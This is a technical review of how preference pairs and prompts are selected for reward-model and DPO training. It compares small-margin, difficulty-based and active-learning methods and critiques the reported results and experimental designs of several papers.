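The reward models trained on the smallest margins beat those trained on random pairs on all four collections, by 1.3 to 4.0 points. They beat the full set only on SHP. An extra experiment on HH gave the same order as the other three collections, with 70.5% for the smallest margins, 68.0% for random pairs and 71.1% for the full set. (The method also mostly beat Selective DPO, which drops difficult pairs, and two diversity-based methods.)

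Qi and colleagues claim that training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins beats training on the full set "in over 67.5% of cases". Their reward-model results include 20 such comparisons, covering RewardBench's four sections and its total for each of four collections. The subset wins 11 of them, or 55%. It wins 10 of 16 (62.5%) without the totals, and 18 of 28 (64%) if the eight DPO comparisons are added to the original 20. Four of the nine reward-model losses are on reasoning.

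Qi and colleagues describe the totals as averages, but the totals don't match the plain averages of the four section scores. With plain averages, the subset beats the full set on three of the four collections instead of one. Whether the method beats the full set for reward models therefore depends on how one averages the scores, but it beats random pairs either way.

The DPO results look better. The smallest-margin subset beat the full set in seven of eight comparisons, counting both length-controlled and ordinary win rates, and lost the eighth by 0.03 points. However, the random 10% also beat the full set in four of the eight, so the full set was not a strong baseline. The smallest-margin subset beat the random pairs by 0.9 to 1.3 points in all four length-controlled comparisons. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so a win rate near 18% has a standard error of more than a point. No single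 lead is therefore conclusive, though four leads in the same direction are better evidence.

### The gradient below zero

Qi and colleagues justify the method with the weight in the DPO gradient, σ(−implicit margin). They state that this weight peaks at 0.5 when the margin is zero, so near-ties produce the largest updates. But the weight rises above 0.5 when the margin is negative, and approaches 1 as the margin falls further, as a limit in their own derivation shows. They set negative margins aside as undesirable, reasoning that well-aligned preference data has none. Real datasets have many, and according to a footnote, the method ranks pairs by signed margin. It therefore ranks first the pairs in which the selector most strongly favours the rejected response, rather than near-ties.

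They also argue from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the selector is about which response is better:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), with p = σ(implicit margin).

Entropy does peak at a margin of zero, so it recommends different pairs from the gradient weight:

| Implicit margin | Weight on the gradient | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
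| 2 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Ranking by entropy would keep the pairs with the smallest absolute margins and drop both the very negative and the very positive ones, whereas ranking by signed margin keeps the very negative ones first.

A large share of the selected pairs probably have negative margins. The method keeps the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, so a pair with a positive margin is selected only if the selector agrees with more than 90% of the labels in the collection. That is unlikely for human labels, since Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for any model on HH and TL;DR at 60 to 70%. Qi and colleagues don't report the agreement rate, but every pair selected from SHP and HH may well have a negative margin.

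The argument has another gap, because the gradient weight depends on the margin of the model being trained, but the method measures the selector's margin. At the start of DPO, the target model's implicit margin is zero for every pair, and a reward model has no implicit margin. The argument works only if the pairs that one trained model ranks wrongly are also the ones that another model learns slowly. Qi and colleagues tried two other selectors on Skywork, one from the Gemma-2 family and one from Tulu 3. The resulting reward models reached 74.9% and 75.0%, compared with 75.9% for the Llama-3 selector and 71.9% for random pairs. They infer that pairs that are difficult for one model are generally difficult for all, but the test shows only that three different selectors all found useful subsets.

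### Why the disputed labels did not ruin the results

Disputed labels are wrong more often than others. Huang and colleagues took pairs labelled by a reward model and scored them in two ways, both favouring large explicit and small implicit margins, then had GPT-4 re-judge the top 10% under each score. GPT-4 agreed with the labels much less often when the score used signed margins, which bring in disputed pairs, than when it used absolute margins. Deng and colleagues also found that pairs with very negative implicit margins harm DPO.

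When Qi and colleagues kept only the 5% of SHP with the lowest margins, accuracy fell to 62.8%, six points below a random 10%. Accuracy peaked at 71.1% when they kept 15%, and changed little above that. Too little data is unlikely to explain the poor result at 5%, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the 10% of Skywork that worked well. The pairs with the most negative margins may have so many wrong labels that they do harm unless mixed with other pairs. One bad training run could also explain the result.

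The method probably works at 10% partly because many of the disputed labels are right. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter model is an unreliable measure of which response is better. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a similar setup, a DPO-trained Llama-3 8B model agreed with the labels on only 54 to 63% of pairs, depending on the selection method. When the label is right and the selector is wrong, the pair corrects a mistake that the target model may also make.

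Length probably plays a part too. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so long responses tend to produce large margins, both positive and negative. If the selected pairs were mostly near-ties, they should be shorter than average. The pairs that Qi and colleagues selected from Skywork were about 7% longer, which fits a selection from the negative end and suggests that some of the negative margins come from length rather than bad labels. Length doesn't explain the whole result, however, because keeping the longest 10% of Skywork gave 73.0%, well short of 75.9%. Dividing each implicit reward by the response's length before ranking also lowered accuracy, to 74.2%.

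These explanations remain conjectures. Qi and colleagues varied the selector, the retention rate and the treatment of length, but they did not compare signed with absolute margins, drop pairs with negative margins, or have an independent judge check the selected labels. Their results are evidence that the 10% of pairs with the lowest signed margins is a useful subset of these collections, but not that near-ties are useful. Lin and colleagues selected near-ties on HH by absolute explicit margin, and the resulting reward models were less accurate than guessing.

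### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

The case for small margins is stronger when the aim is to decide which pairs to send to annotators. Suppose a model scores the better response 2 points higher in each of 1,000 pairs, and that this is the true margin. Judges will label about 880 of these pairs correctly and 120 wrongly. After labelling, the 880 have a signed margin of 2 and the 120 a signed margin of −2, so a selector that keeps the lowest margins will select the mislabelled pairs first. A selector that ranks the pairs before labelling has only the absolute margin, which is the same for all 1,000, so about 12% of the pairs it picks will be mislabelled. At this stage, a small margin means the model's prediction is uncertain, and the judge's label adds new information.

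Yang and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO, in which a developer repeatedly samples new responses from the model, has them labelled, and trains the model on the results. They first trained Llama-3 8B on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They then sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 further prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt, and selected pairs by absolute implicit margin. In one set of experiments, they chose the pair with the smallest or largest margin for each prompt. In another, they took one random pair per prompt and ranked these pairs by margin across the whole collection. PairRM labelled the pairs in place of human annotators.

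Selecting pairs with small margins worked better than random selection in both cases, and random selection worked better than selecting pairs with large margins. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made the model worse. Over three rounds with 5,000 labels each, models trained on small margins kept improving, while those trained on random pairs improved at first and then declined. Labels also helped more in the early rounds. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 13.5% when Yang and colleagues used most of the labelling budget early, and 12.1% when they used most of it late.

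This test favors small-margin pairs because PairRM labels them, and a fixed model probably labels near-ties more consistently than people would. Yang and colleagues also assume that every label costs the same, though they acknowledge that some pairs are harder to annotate. A person may need much longer to choose between two similar answers, and may choose differently the next day.

### Confident mistakes

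Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, recommend the opposite: labeling the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins, hoping to find cases where the model is confidently wrong. They tested this on two models of about 800 million parameters, with GPT-4 as annotator and judge. On TL;DR, the model trained on 512 selected pairs beat human-written summaries 60% of the time, compared with 56% for random pairs. When the task was to complete film reviews positively, the win rate against the starting model was 82% with 256 selected pairs and 76% with random ones, but the gap shrank to 2 points with 768. The first batch of 128 made no clear difference, as expected, since every implicit margin is zero before training.

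The gradient weight shows when each rule should work. Let m be the absolute implicit margin of an unlabelled pair and q the probability that the judge disagrees with the model. Once the label arrives, the weight on the gradient will be, on average,

(1 − q) · σ(−m) + q · σ(m).

This is 0.5 when m is zero. When m is larger, it exceeds 0.5 only if q does, so large-margin pairs produce bigger updates than near-ties only if the model gets more than half of them wrong. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model disagreed with the labels on 37 to 39% of the large-margin pairs, so small margins were the better choice. Muldrew and colleagues' models had almost no preference training, and histograms of their selected pairs show many confident mistakes. Yang and colleagues also attribute the two papers' disagreement to this difference in starting conditions.

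With newer models, the benefit of Muldrew and colleagues' rule seems to disappear. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the version that first picks the prompts on which the model's answers vary most and then the pairs with the largest absolute margins. The paper used four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and judges ranging from a small reward model to the GPT-5 family. The rule had no consistent advantage in win rate over random pairs, although each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did sometimes prevent a collapse. In harmlessness training with one of the judges, Gemma-2B lost almost nothing on general benchmarks with selected pairs, but an average of 9.6 points with random pairs, because some runs went badly wrong. The paper calls the method uncertainty-based, but its last step picks the pairs the model is most certain about,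 so the negative result doesn't count against choosing small margins.

### How much a label on a near-tie is worth

Under the Bradley-Terry model, one label carries Fisher information of p(1 − p) about a pair's margin, where p is the probability that the judge prefers the better response. This information is largest for a tie. The same expression gives the gradient noise, which is a reason to prune near-ties. Both uses are correct, because a single label on a near-tie is weak evidence of which response is better, but repeated labels give a more precise estimate of a small margin than of a large one. At a large margin, nearly all the labels come out the same way.

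Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, turn this into a rule for spending labels. Earlier methods mostly pick the pairs whose margins have the widest confidence intervals. Zhao and Jun pick pairs whose interval includes zero, since those are the only ones for which the better response is still in doubt. A margin known to lie between 1 and 5 needs no more labels, although its interval is wide, while one between −0.3 and 0.5 does. In theory, the best allocation of labels minimizes the largest value, over all pairs, of

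standard error of the estimated margin / |true margin|.

They report better reward-model accuracy than existing methods on real and synthetic preference data.

The drawback of this rule is that it aims to rank every pair correctly. If annotators had to settle each pair separately, a pair with a true margin of 0.2 would need about 40 times as many labels as one with a margin of 2. The algorithms avoid much of this extra labeling by sharing information between similar pairs, but they still direct labels to the comparisons where a mistake reduces quality the least. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should learn the relative quality of all responses, not only pick the best one.

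A model can be unsure about a pair because it hasn't learned enough yet, or because people disagree about the pair, in which case more labels will never produce a clear winner. The implicit margin can be small in either case, so *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) targets only the uncertainty that more training could remove. It also favours varied prompts, because the most uncertain pairs are often similar and labelling all of them would be wasteful.

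*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against seeking out near-ties. Its system generates responses to each prompt with a pool of 30 language models, predicts each response's quality with an error range, and sends one pair per prompt to a judge model. The paper compares several ways of choosing that pair, including picking the most uncertain comparison. Two rules for choosing pairs with a large predicted quality gap did best overall, both for reward models and for DPO. One of them picks the pair whose gap would be largest if the prediction errors were all favourable. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from standard methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

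This conflicts less with Yang and colleagues' result than it seems to. Melikidze and colleagues predict quality with a separate reward model, so their rules select pairs with a large explicit margin, whereas Yang and colleagues select pairs with a small implicit one. A pair can have both if one response is clearly better but the language model has not yet learned to prefer it.

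## Dropping pairs too difficult for the model

A model can have a small or negative implicit margin on a pair because it hasn't learned the pair yet, or because it can't learn it. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, ICML 2025) argues that pairs beyond a model's ability make DPO worse even when the labels are right, so developers should drop them. On this account, larger models can use harder pairs. Dropping the harder half of UltraFeedback gave large gains on chat benchmarks, but the experiments only partly separate pairs that are too difficult from pairs with wrong labels.

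### When a model learns a pair

Gao and colleagues start from the order in which a model comes to rank pairs correctly. They run DPO on part of a collection and track the implicit margins of pairs outside that part. The learned step of a pair is the earliest training step after which its margin stays above a threshold δ:

learned step = min { t : implicit margin at step s > δ for every s > t }.

They set δ to 0.4, which means the model gives the chosen response a 60% chance of winning under Bradley-Terry. A pair that passes the threshold at step 100, drops back at step 300 and passes it permanently at step 500 has a learned step of 500. A later learned step means a more difficult pair.

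Gao and colleagues measured the learned steps of 300 UltraFeedback test pairs in 40 training runs. They trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters ten times each, using a different sample of training pairs each time. The learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and ranking the pairs by learned step gave much the same order in every run. They conclude that difficulty is a property of the pair rather than of a particular run.

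Finding the learned step means evaluating the pairs after every update, which takes too much compute for a whole collection. As a cheaper substitute, they use validation loss, the DPO loss on a pair under a model that did not train on it:

validation loss = −log σ(held-out implicit margin),

where the margin comes from a model trained with DPO on other pairs from the collection. For each of the four models, the rank correlation between average learned step and average validation loss was 0.92 to 0.93. A high correlation was to be expected, because both measures come from the same margin, and a pair that passes 0.4 early will usually have a large margin at the end of training. The result justifies using one in place of the other, but it is not independent evidence that either measures difficulty.

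The stable learning order doesn't show that the pairs are difficult rather than mislabelled either. A mislabelled pair contradicts the other pairs, so every run will learn it late or never. Gao and colleagues print examples that illustrate this, taken from Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small collection of high-quality pairs, and ranked for Mistral 7B. In each of the three easiest pairs, the rejected response gushes, with giggles and bounces between asterisks, while the chosen response simply does the task. In one of the three hardest pairs, the chosen response to a multiple-choice question about World Cup tickets gushes, and the rejected one is just "Yes." A model that has learned from the rest of the collection to avoid gushing will get this pair wrong. Validation loss thus measures how far a pair departs from the pattern in the other pairs, which can happen because the pair is difficult, its label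 is wrong, or its style is unusual.

### The procedure

In Selective DPO, their method based on validation loss, Gao and colleagues first split the collection at random into two halves. They train one model on each half with DPO and use it to compute the validation loss of every pair in the other half. They repeat this with two more random splits, which gives six selectors (which they call reference models) and three validation losses for every pair. They average the three losses, keep the pairs with the lowest averages, and run DPO on those pairs from easiest to hardest.

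This takes more compute than ordinary DPO, which needs one pass through the full set. Six training runs, each on half the collection, add up to three passes, and scoring and the final run on the selected half add more. The aim is a better model, and the total is still modest, at about 8 hours on one H100 GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model. Using more than six selectors improved the results further, but Gao and colleagues judged six a reasonable compromise.

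To test the effect of difficult pairs, one study trained Mistral 7B, Qwen-2.5 7B, Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B on UltraFeedback and the Argilla collection. It compared random order, easy-to-hard order, and a shuffled subset of the easiest pairs (50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of Argilla). With sorted pairs, performance fell once training reached the difficult ones. On UltraFeedback, the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4%. The shuffled easy pairs did about as well as the sorted ones, so the benefit comes almost entirely from leaving out the difficult pairs rather than from the order.

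In these runs, the reward model ArmoRM judged answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts against those of GPT-4 Turbo. Gao and colleagues used the results to set the retention rate for UltraFeedback at 50%, then tested the final models on AlpacaEval 2, which has the same prompts but a different judge. They therefore tuned the retention rate partly on the test.

### Benchmark results

The table shows win rates in percent for models trained on UltraFeedback. SimPO and WPO are variants of DPO with a modified loss. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which uses fewer computing resources.

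| Method | Mistral 7B: length-controlled | Mistral 7B: ordinary | Mistral 7B: Arena-Hard | Llama-3 8B: length-controlled | Llama-3 8B: ordinary | Llama-3 8B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 22.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 |
| WPO | 24.4 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
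| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |
| Selective DPO with LoRA | 25.4 | 27.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 18.3 | 22.7 |

The lay summary of *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* gives the gain over DPO as 9 to 16 points, which is the gain in ordinary win rate. After correcting for length, the gain is still large, at 12 points for Mistral and about 7 for Llama-3. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers.

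Selective DPO's lead over WPO is less certain. On Llama-3 it is 1.8 points in length-controlled win rate, not much more than one standard error. On Arena-Hard it is 0.3 points for Mistral and 1.0 for Llama-3. With LoRA, Selective DPO falls behind both SimPO and WPO on Llama-3. On Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 it has the best ordinary win rate, but its length-controlled win rate is comparable to theirs.

The DPO scores come from the SimPO paper rather than from new runs, and the table doesn't include a model trained on a random half of UltraFeedback. Some of the gain over DPO could therefore come from differences in training or from using fewer pairs. These are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the earlier experiment the researchers tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO, reused it for the easy pairs, and still got better results with the easy pairs.

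Outside chat, Selective DPO often did worse than ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues ran six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and Selective DPO's average score was lower than DPO's for three of the four models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Selective DPO scored lower for all four. Mistral had the largest drop. It scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% with DPO, and 14.5% with Selective DPO.

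The paper gives two reasons for the drop. Math pairs are often difficult, so the method removes many of them. The model also tended to give correct answers in a conversational style, while the test requires the number in a fixed format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought Mistral back to 28.6% on GSM8K and raised its average over the six tests from 58.4% to 62.1%, above DPO's 60.5%. A cut-off that suits open-ended chat can therefore remove most of the useful training pairs for another subject.

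### Are the difficult pairs just mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues tested three other explanations for the harm from difficult pairs, all with Mistral 7B on the Argilla collection. To test whether the labels were wrong, they flipped the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest validation loss, but performance fell as before. To test whether the difficult pairs made the model forget the easy ones, they put some randomly chosen pairs into every batch of the sorted data, which made no difference. They also raised and lowered the learning rate, which neither reduced nor delayed the drop.

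The mixing and learning-rate tests are reasonable, but the flipping test can detect wrong labels only if they make up more than half of the hardest 40% of pairs. Flipping every label in that group also makes the correct ones wrong, so if 30% of the labels were wrong, the error rate would rise from 30% to 70%. The test shows that most of the difficult pairs are not mislabelled, but it doesn't show whether a large minority is, or whether that minority causes the harm.

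A better test, run on UltraFeedback, flipped only the labels that disagreed with ArmoRM's scores. This raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama-3, far less than Selective DPO did. Label errors that ArmoRM can detect are therefore not the main problem, although it may miss many others.

Other observations suggest that wrong labels do collect among the difficult pairs. Gao and colleagues describe two of the three hardest Argilla pairs as mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short line about a ferry trip. The rejected response supplies it, while the chosen one adds a long, unrequested description of the Inside Passage. Difficult pairs also tended to have more negative explicit margins, which can indicate a wrong label, though the distributions for easy and difficult pairs overlapped heavily. Difficult pairs did more harm in UltraFeedback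 than in the cleaner Argilla collection, which also suggests that many of them are mislabelled.

The three examples printed from near the 60th percentile of validation loss, by contrast, all have correct labels. Two of them require skills that a 7-billion-parameter model may well lack: adding a 15-digit number to an 8-digit one, and translating a Japanese sentence into Filipino. These pairs are difficult because of their prompts, not because the two responses are close in quality. Three examples at each level are too few to show how common hard prompts and bad labels are. Most likely, the difficult end contains both, with bad labels more common towards the extreme. To find out which of the two harms training, one could have an independent judge relabel the difficult pairs and then train on those whose labels it confirms.

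### Larger models and harder pairs

The main evidence that a model's ability matters comes from three sizes of Qwen-2.5, trained on the Argilla collection sorted from easy to hard. Gao and colleagues ran each size ten times, plotted the win rate under ArmoRM against the share of the collection used, and fitted a parabola. The parabola peaked at 64% of the collection for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. Wibisono and colleagues similarly found that smaller base models gained most from easy pairs, although they defined difficulty by an oracle's explicit margin.

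The three peaks are less precise than they look. A parabola is symmetric around its peak, whereas a training curve may rise quickly, level off and then decline slowly. The fit uses all the points, so the early part of the curve affects where the peak falls. ArmoRM also only approximates the final benchmarks' judges and may have its own stylistic biases. Three sizes of one model on one small dataset are not enough to predict the best share for a 70-billion-parameter model or for another dataset.

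Sorting also ties the difficulty of the pairs to the amount of training, because a model that has reached the hardest pairs has taken more steps than one that has seen only the easy pairs. If larger models benefit from more steps, or degrade less from too many, their peaks would come later even if difficulty played no part. Training every model for the same number of steps, on subsets with different difficulty cut-offs, would remove this problem.

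A later peak for larger models is also compatible with wrong labels harming training. A larger model may learn to rank some correctly labelled math or translation pairs that a smaller one gets wrong. Those pairs would then move towards the easy end of its ranking, leaving a smaller, more heavily mislabelled group at the hard end. The best share of pairs to keep would therefore rise with model size.

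If difficulty depends on ability, the selectors should resemble the model that will train on the pairs. Gao and colleagues tested this by sorting pairs with 3-billion-parameter selectors and training a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The ordering helped, but slightly less than one from 7-billion-parameter selectors. They also report that pairs easy for a small model are mostly easy for a large one. Much of that overlap would occur by chance. They count 64% of the collection as easy for the smallest model and 81% as easy for the largest, so 81% of the smallest model's easy pairs would be easy for the largest even if the two rankings were unrelated.

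### Another use for difficult pairs

Pairs that hurt training under DPO may still be useful under a different loss. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep the difficult pairs but train only on their chosen responses. They measure difficulty by the gap between the dataset's two ratings, where a narrower gap means a harder pair, so the measure takes no extra compute. When they ran DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs at each of three difficulty levels, Llama-3 8B did best with the widest gaps and worst with the narrowest.

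They link the harm to likelihood displacement. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can fall while the model makes both responses less likely, provided that the rejected one loses more. This happens most readily when the responses are similar. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen response avoids the problem:

SFT loss = −(1/T) Σ log π(y⁺ₜ | x, y⁺ before token t),

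where T is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. The loss contains no rejected response, so it can only push the probability of the chosen one up.

Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, from the widest gap to the narrowest. It then applies the SFT loss to the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of UltraFeedback. They report that the second phase improved results on AlpacaEval 2, especially the length-controlled win rate, and attribute part of the improvement to shorter answers.

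The result does not show whether the pairs are hard or mislabelled, because switching to the SFT loss should help in either case. With a wrong label, DPO pushes the model away from the better response, whereas the SFT loss on a near-tie only makes the model imitate the slightly worse of two similar answers. These are also not the same pairs that Selective DPO drops, because GPT-4's ratings hardly differed between Gao and colleagues' easy and difficult groups. Still, Gao and colleagues suggest adding an SFT loss to remedy the decline in math.

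### The same ranking in reverse

Selective DPO and the method of Qi and colleagues rank pairs by nearly the same quantity but select from opposite ends of the ranking. Selective DPO keeps the half with the lowest validation loss, while Qi and colleagues keep the 10% with the smallest implicit margins. Validation loss always falls as the held-out implicit margin rises, so with a single selector, sorting pairs from lowest to highest loss gives the same order as sorting them from largest to smallest signed margin. The 10% that Qi and colleagues keep therefore lies entirely within the half that Selective DPO discards.

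In practice, the two rankings differ somewhat. Selective DPO averages three losses, so among pairs with the same mean margin, those whose margins vary more across selectors get a higher loss. Margins of 1, 1 and 1 give an average loss of 0.31, while margins of −1, 1 and 3 give 0.56. Selective DPO also trains its selectors on the collection they rank, starting from the same model as the final run, while Qi and colleagues use an existing DPO-trained Llama-3 model to select pairs for other models. A pair that departs from the rest of UltraFeedback may not stand out when scored by a model trained on other preference data.

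Qi and colleagues compared the two methods directly, limiting every selector to 10% of the pairs. The table shows the reward models' overall accuracy on RewardBench and the length-controlled win rates for DPO on AlpacaEval 2, all in percent.

| Collection | Reward model: Selective DPO | Reward model: smallest margins | Reward model: random | DPO: Selective DPO | DPO: smallest margins | DPO: random |
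|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 69.2 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| Skywork | 73.1 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 17.5 | 20.6 | 19.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.9 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 16.7 | 18.4 | 17.5 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 18.6 |

Selecting the pairs with the smallest margins gave the best results in all eight comparisons, although the reward models on RLHFlow differed by only 0.09 points. Selective DPO beat random selection on all four collections for training reward models, but on none of them for DPO, even though it was designed for DPO.

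This is a poor test of Selective DPO, because 10% is far below the 50% that Gao and colleagues use. They found that very low retention rates hurt performance, since only the simplest pairs remain. Pairs with the lowest validation loss are those that a model ranks correctly after training on other pairs, so a small set of them is likely to repeat a few obvious contrasts, such as plain answers against giggling ones. A larger share adds variety while still leaving out the hardest pairs.

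It is also unclear whether Qi and colleagues ran the original Selective DPO. They describe it as picking pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, but the original method uses no reward model. Elsewhere they mention that it trains models repeatedly, which matches the original, so they may have run the right method and described it incorrectly.

The comparison does show that, at a retention rate of 10%, pairs from the small-margin end of one ranking trained better models than the pairs this version of Selective DPO picked. This counts against any claim that difficult pairs are harmful in general. On UltraFeedback, which both papers used, DPO on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins matched DPO on the full set at 18.4%, whereas Gao and colleagues found that removing the difficult half raised Llama-3's win rate from 18.2% to 24.9%. Parameter count can't explain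 the difference, because the target models in both cases had about 8 billion parameters, but the starting models and the selectors also differed, and either could matter.

In another experiment, closer to the 50% rate, Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the half of the SHP pairs with the smallest margins, roughly the half that Selective DPO would discard. It scored 69.9% on RewardBench, compared with 70.1% for the full set. The difficult half was therefore about as good as the full set for training a reward model, but Gao and colleagues make their claim only for DPO. Neither group ran DPO on the easier half, the harder half and a random half of the same ranked pairs, which would show whether the difficult pairs do harm or merely add little.

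## Selecting by the difficulty and quality of the prompt

A prompt is hard for a model if most of the model's answers to it are poor, and a pair is hard if its two answers are difficult to rank. For example, a small model will nearly always fail to multiply two ten-digit numbers, but anyone with a calculator can rank a right answer above a wrong one. The same model can nearly always name a colour of the rainbow, but nobody can say whether "red" is better than "blue".

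The main experiments on prompt selection train language models, mostly with DPO, and use reward models only to score the answers. The results therefore don't show how prompt selection affects reward-model training, where the effect could be quite different. During RLHF, a reward model has to score whatever the language model writes, including poor answers to hard prompts, so it may need such answers in its training pairs.

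### Hard prompts in self-play training

In self-play preference training, a language model trains with DPO on the best and worst of its own responses, as scored by a reward model. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, measure a prompt's difficulty by the average score of N sampled responses:

mean reward = (1/N) Σ r(x, yᵢ).

One study sampled 10 responses to each of about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts and scored them with a Skywork reward model. It treated prompts whose responses had a lower mean reward as harder.

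Comparing mean rewards between prompts is risky because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt. Still, ranking prompts by mean reward does seem to capture real information. ArmoRM, which learned from absolute ratings, ranked the prompts similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.72. The rankings based on responses from two language models, Tulu 3 and Llama, had a correlation of about 0.68. The hardest quarters of these two rankings, each containing roughly 15,000 prompts, had more than 9,000 in common, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance.

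The evidence that 10 samples are enough is weaker. Xiao and colleagues point out that the distribution of mean rewards hardly changes with 20 samples, but a stable distribution doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. They also cite a p-value below 0.05 as support, although this indicates that the two distributions differ.

The main experiment compared training on the hardest quarter of the prompts with training on each of three random samples of the same size from the other three quarters. Each preference pair came from 5 responses. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

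| Starting model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Other prompts, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Hard prompts still improved every model, but they helped Tulu about 5 points less than other prompts did. The gap for Mistral was smaller, though its three runs on other prompts scored within half a point of each other. Both models did slightly better, with 25% less training, when the hardest quarter of the collection was left out.

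Llama-3.1 8B Instruct had almost no gap. Xiao and colleagues conclude that stronger models can use harder prompts. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* makes a similar argument about preference pairs. But Tulu 3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B Instruct are the same size and share a base model, so the difference between them is in post-training. The comparison shows that a better-trained model may tolerate hard prompts, but it provides little evidence about larger models.

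### Attempts to rescue the hard prompts

Xiao and colleagues first tried to keep the hard prompts and make them more useful. Training Tulu on the full set in random order gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.4%, and ordering the prompts from easy to hard gave 33.8%. They then tried to improve the chosen responses by taking the best of 20 samples instead of 5, which gave 33.6% for the hardest 20% of prompts and 33.2% for the hardest 40%. Taking the chosen responses from Llama-3 70B Instruct made no difference for the hardest 20%, but lowered the win rate to 26.1% for the hardest 40%.

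Removing hard prompts worked better. Tulu's win rate was highest without the hardest 30% of prompts, at 36.9%, compared with 33.5% when a random 30% was removed. Mistral did best without the hardest 50%, which raised its win rate from 29.2% to 31.0%, while removing a random half left it at 29.3%. The researchers suggest using a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2 to choose what share of prompts to remove. They also report their results on AlpacaEval 2, so these gains are probably a little overstated. On Arena-Hard, the gains over the full set were only 0.6 and 0.5 points.

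The most convincing support comes from repeating the experiment on Tulu with two other reward models. Removing the hardest 30% raised the win rate by 2.6 points with ArmoRM and by 2.3 points with a reward model from the RewardBench 2 project, and in both cases it did better than random removal.

### Filtering out bad prompts

Poor answers can also mean that there is something wrong with the prompt. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, start from this idea. If a prompt is vague or nonsensical, they argue, a model has to guess what the user wants, so some of its answers will be poor and their quality will vary widely. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), keeps a prompt if it passes three tests:

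- The rejected response has a high reward.
- The rejected response is long.
- The reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses is small.

Yu and colleagues tested RIP on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Llama-3.1 8B Instruct wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 opening prompts, ArmoRM scored them, and the best and worst responses to each prompt formed a pair. They tried cut-offs at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the median worked best for all three tests, leaving 4,538 prompts. The table compares DPO on these prompts with DPO on data selected by two other filters. One uses Llama-3.1 405B to judge whether each prompt is useful, and the other keeps pairs whose two responses share many words.

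| Filter | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.1 405B as prompt judge | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Word overlap between responses | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP without the gap test | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

RIP also beat unfiltered WildChat prompts at every training-set size tested, so the improvement doesn't come simply from using fewer pairs. Its lead over the other filters is large on AlpacaEval 2 but only about a point on Arena-Hard, which is within the margin of error.

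Removing the gap test from RIP lowers the length-controlled win rate by only 0.7 points and the WildBench score by 0.1, although the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate drops by 4.3. RIP therefore gives only weak evidence for choosing small margins. The gap is also between the best and worst of 64 answers, so it measures how widely a model's answers to a prompt vary. *Finding the Sweet Spot* is a better test of the margin's own effect because it varied the margin while keeping the prompts fixed.

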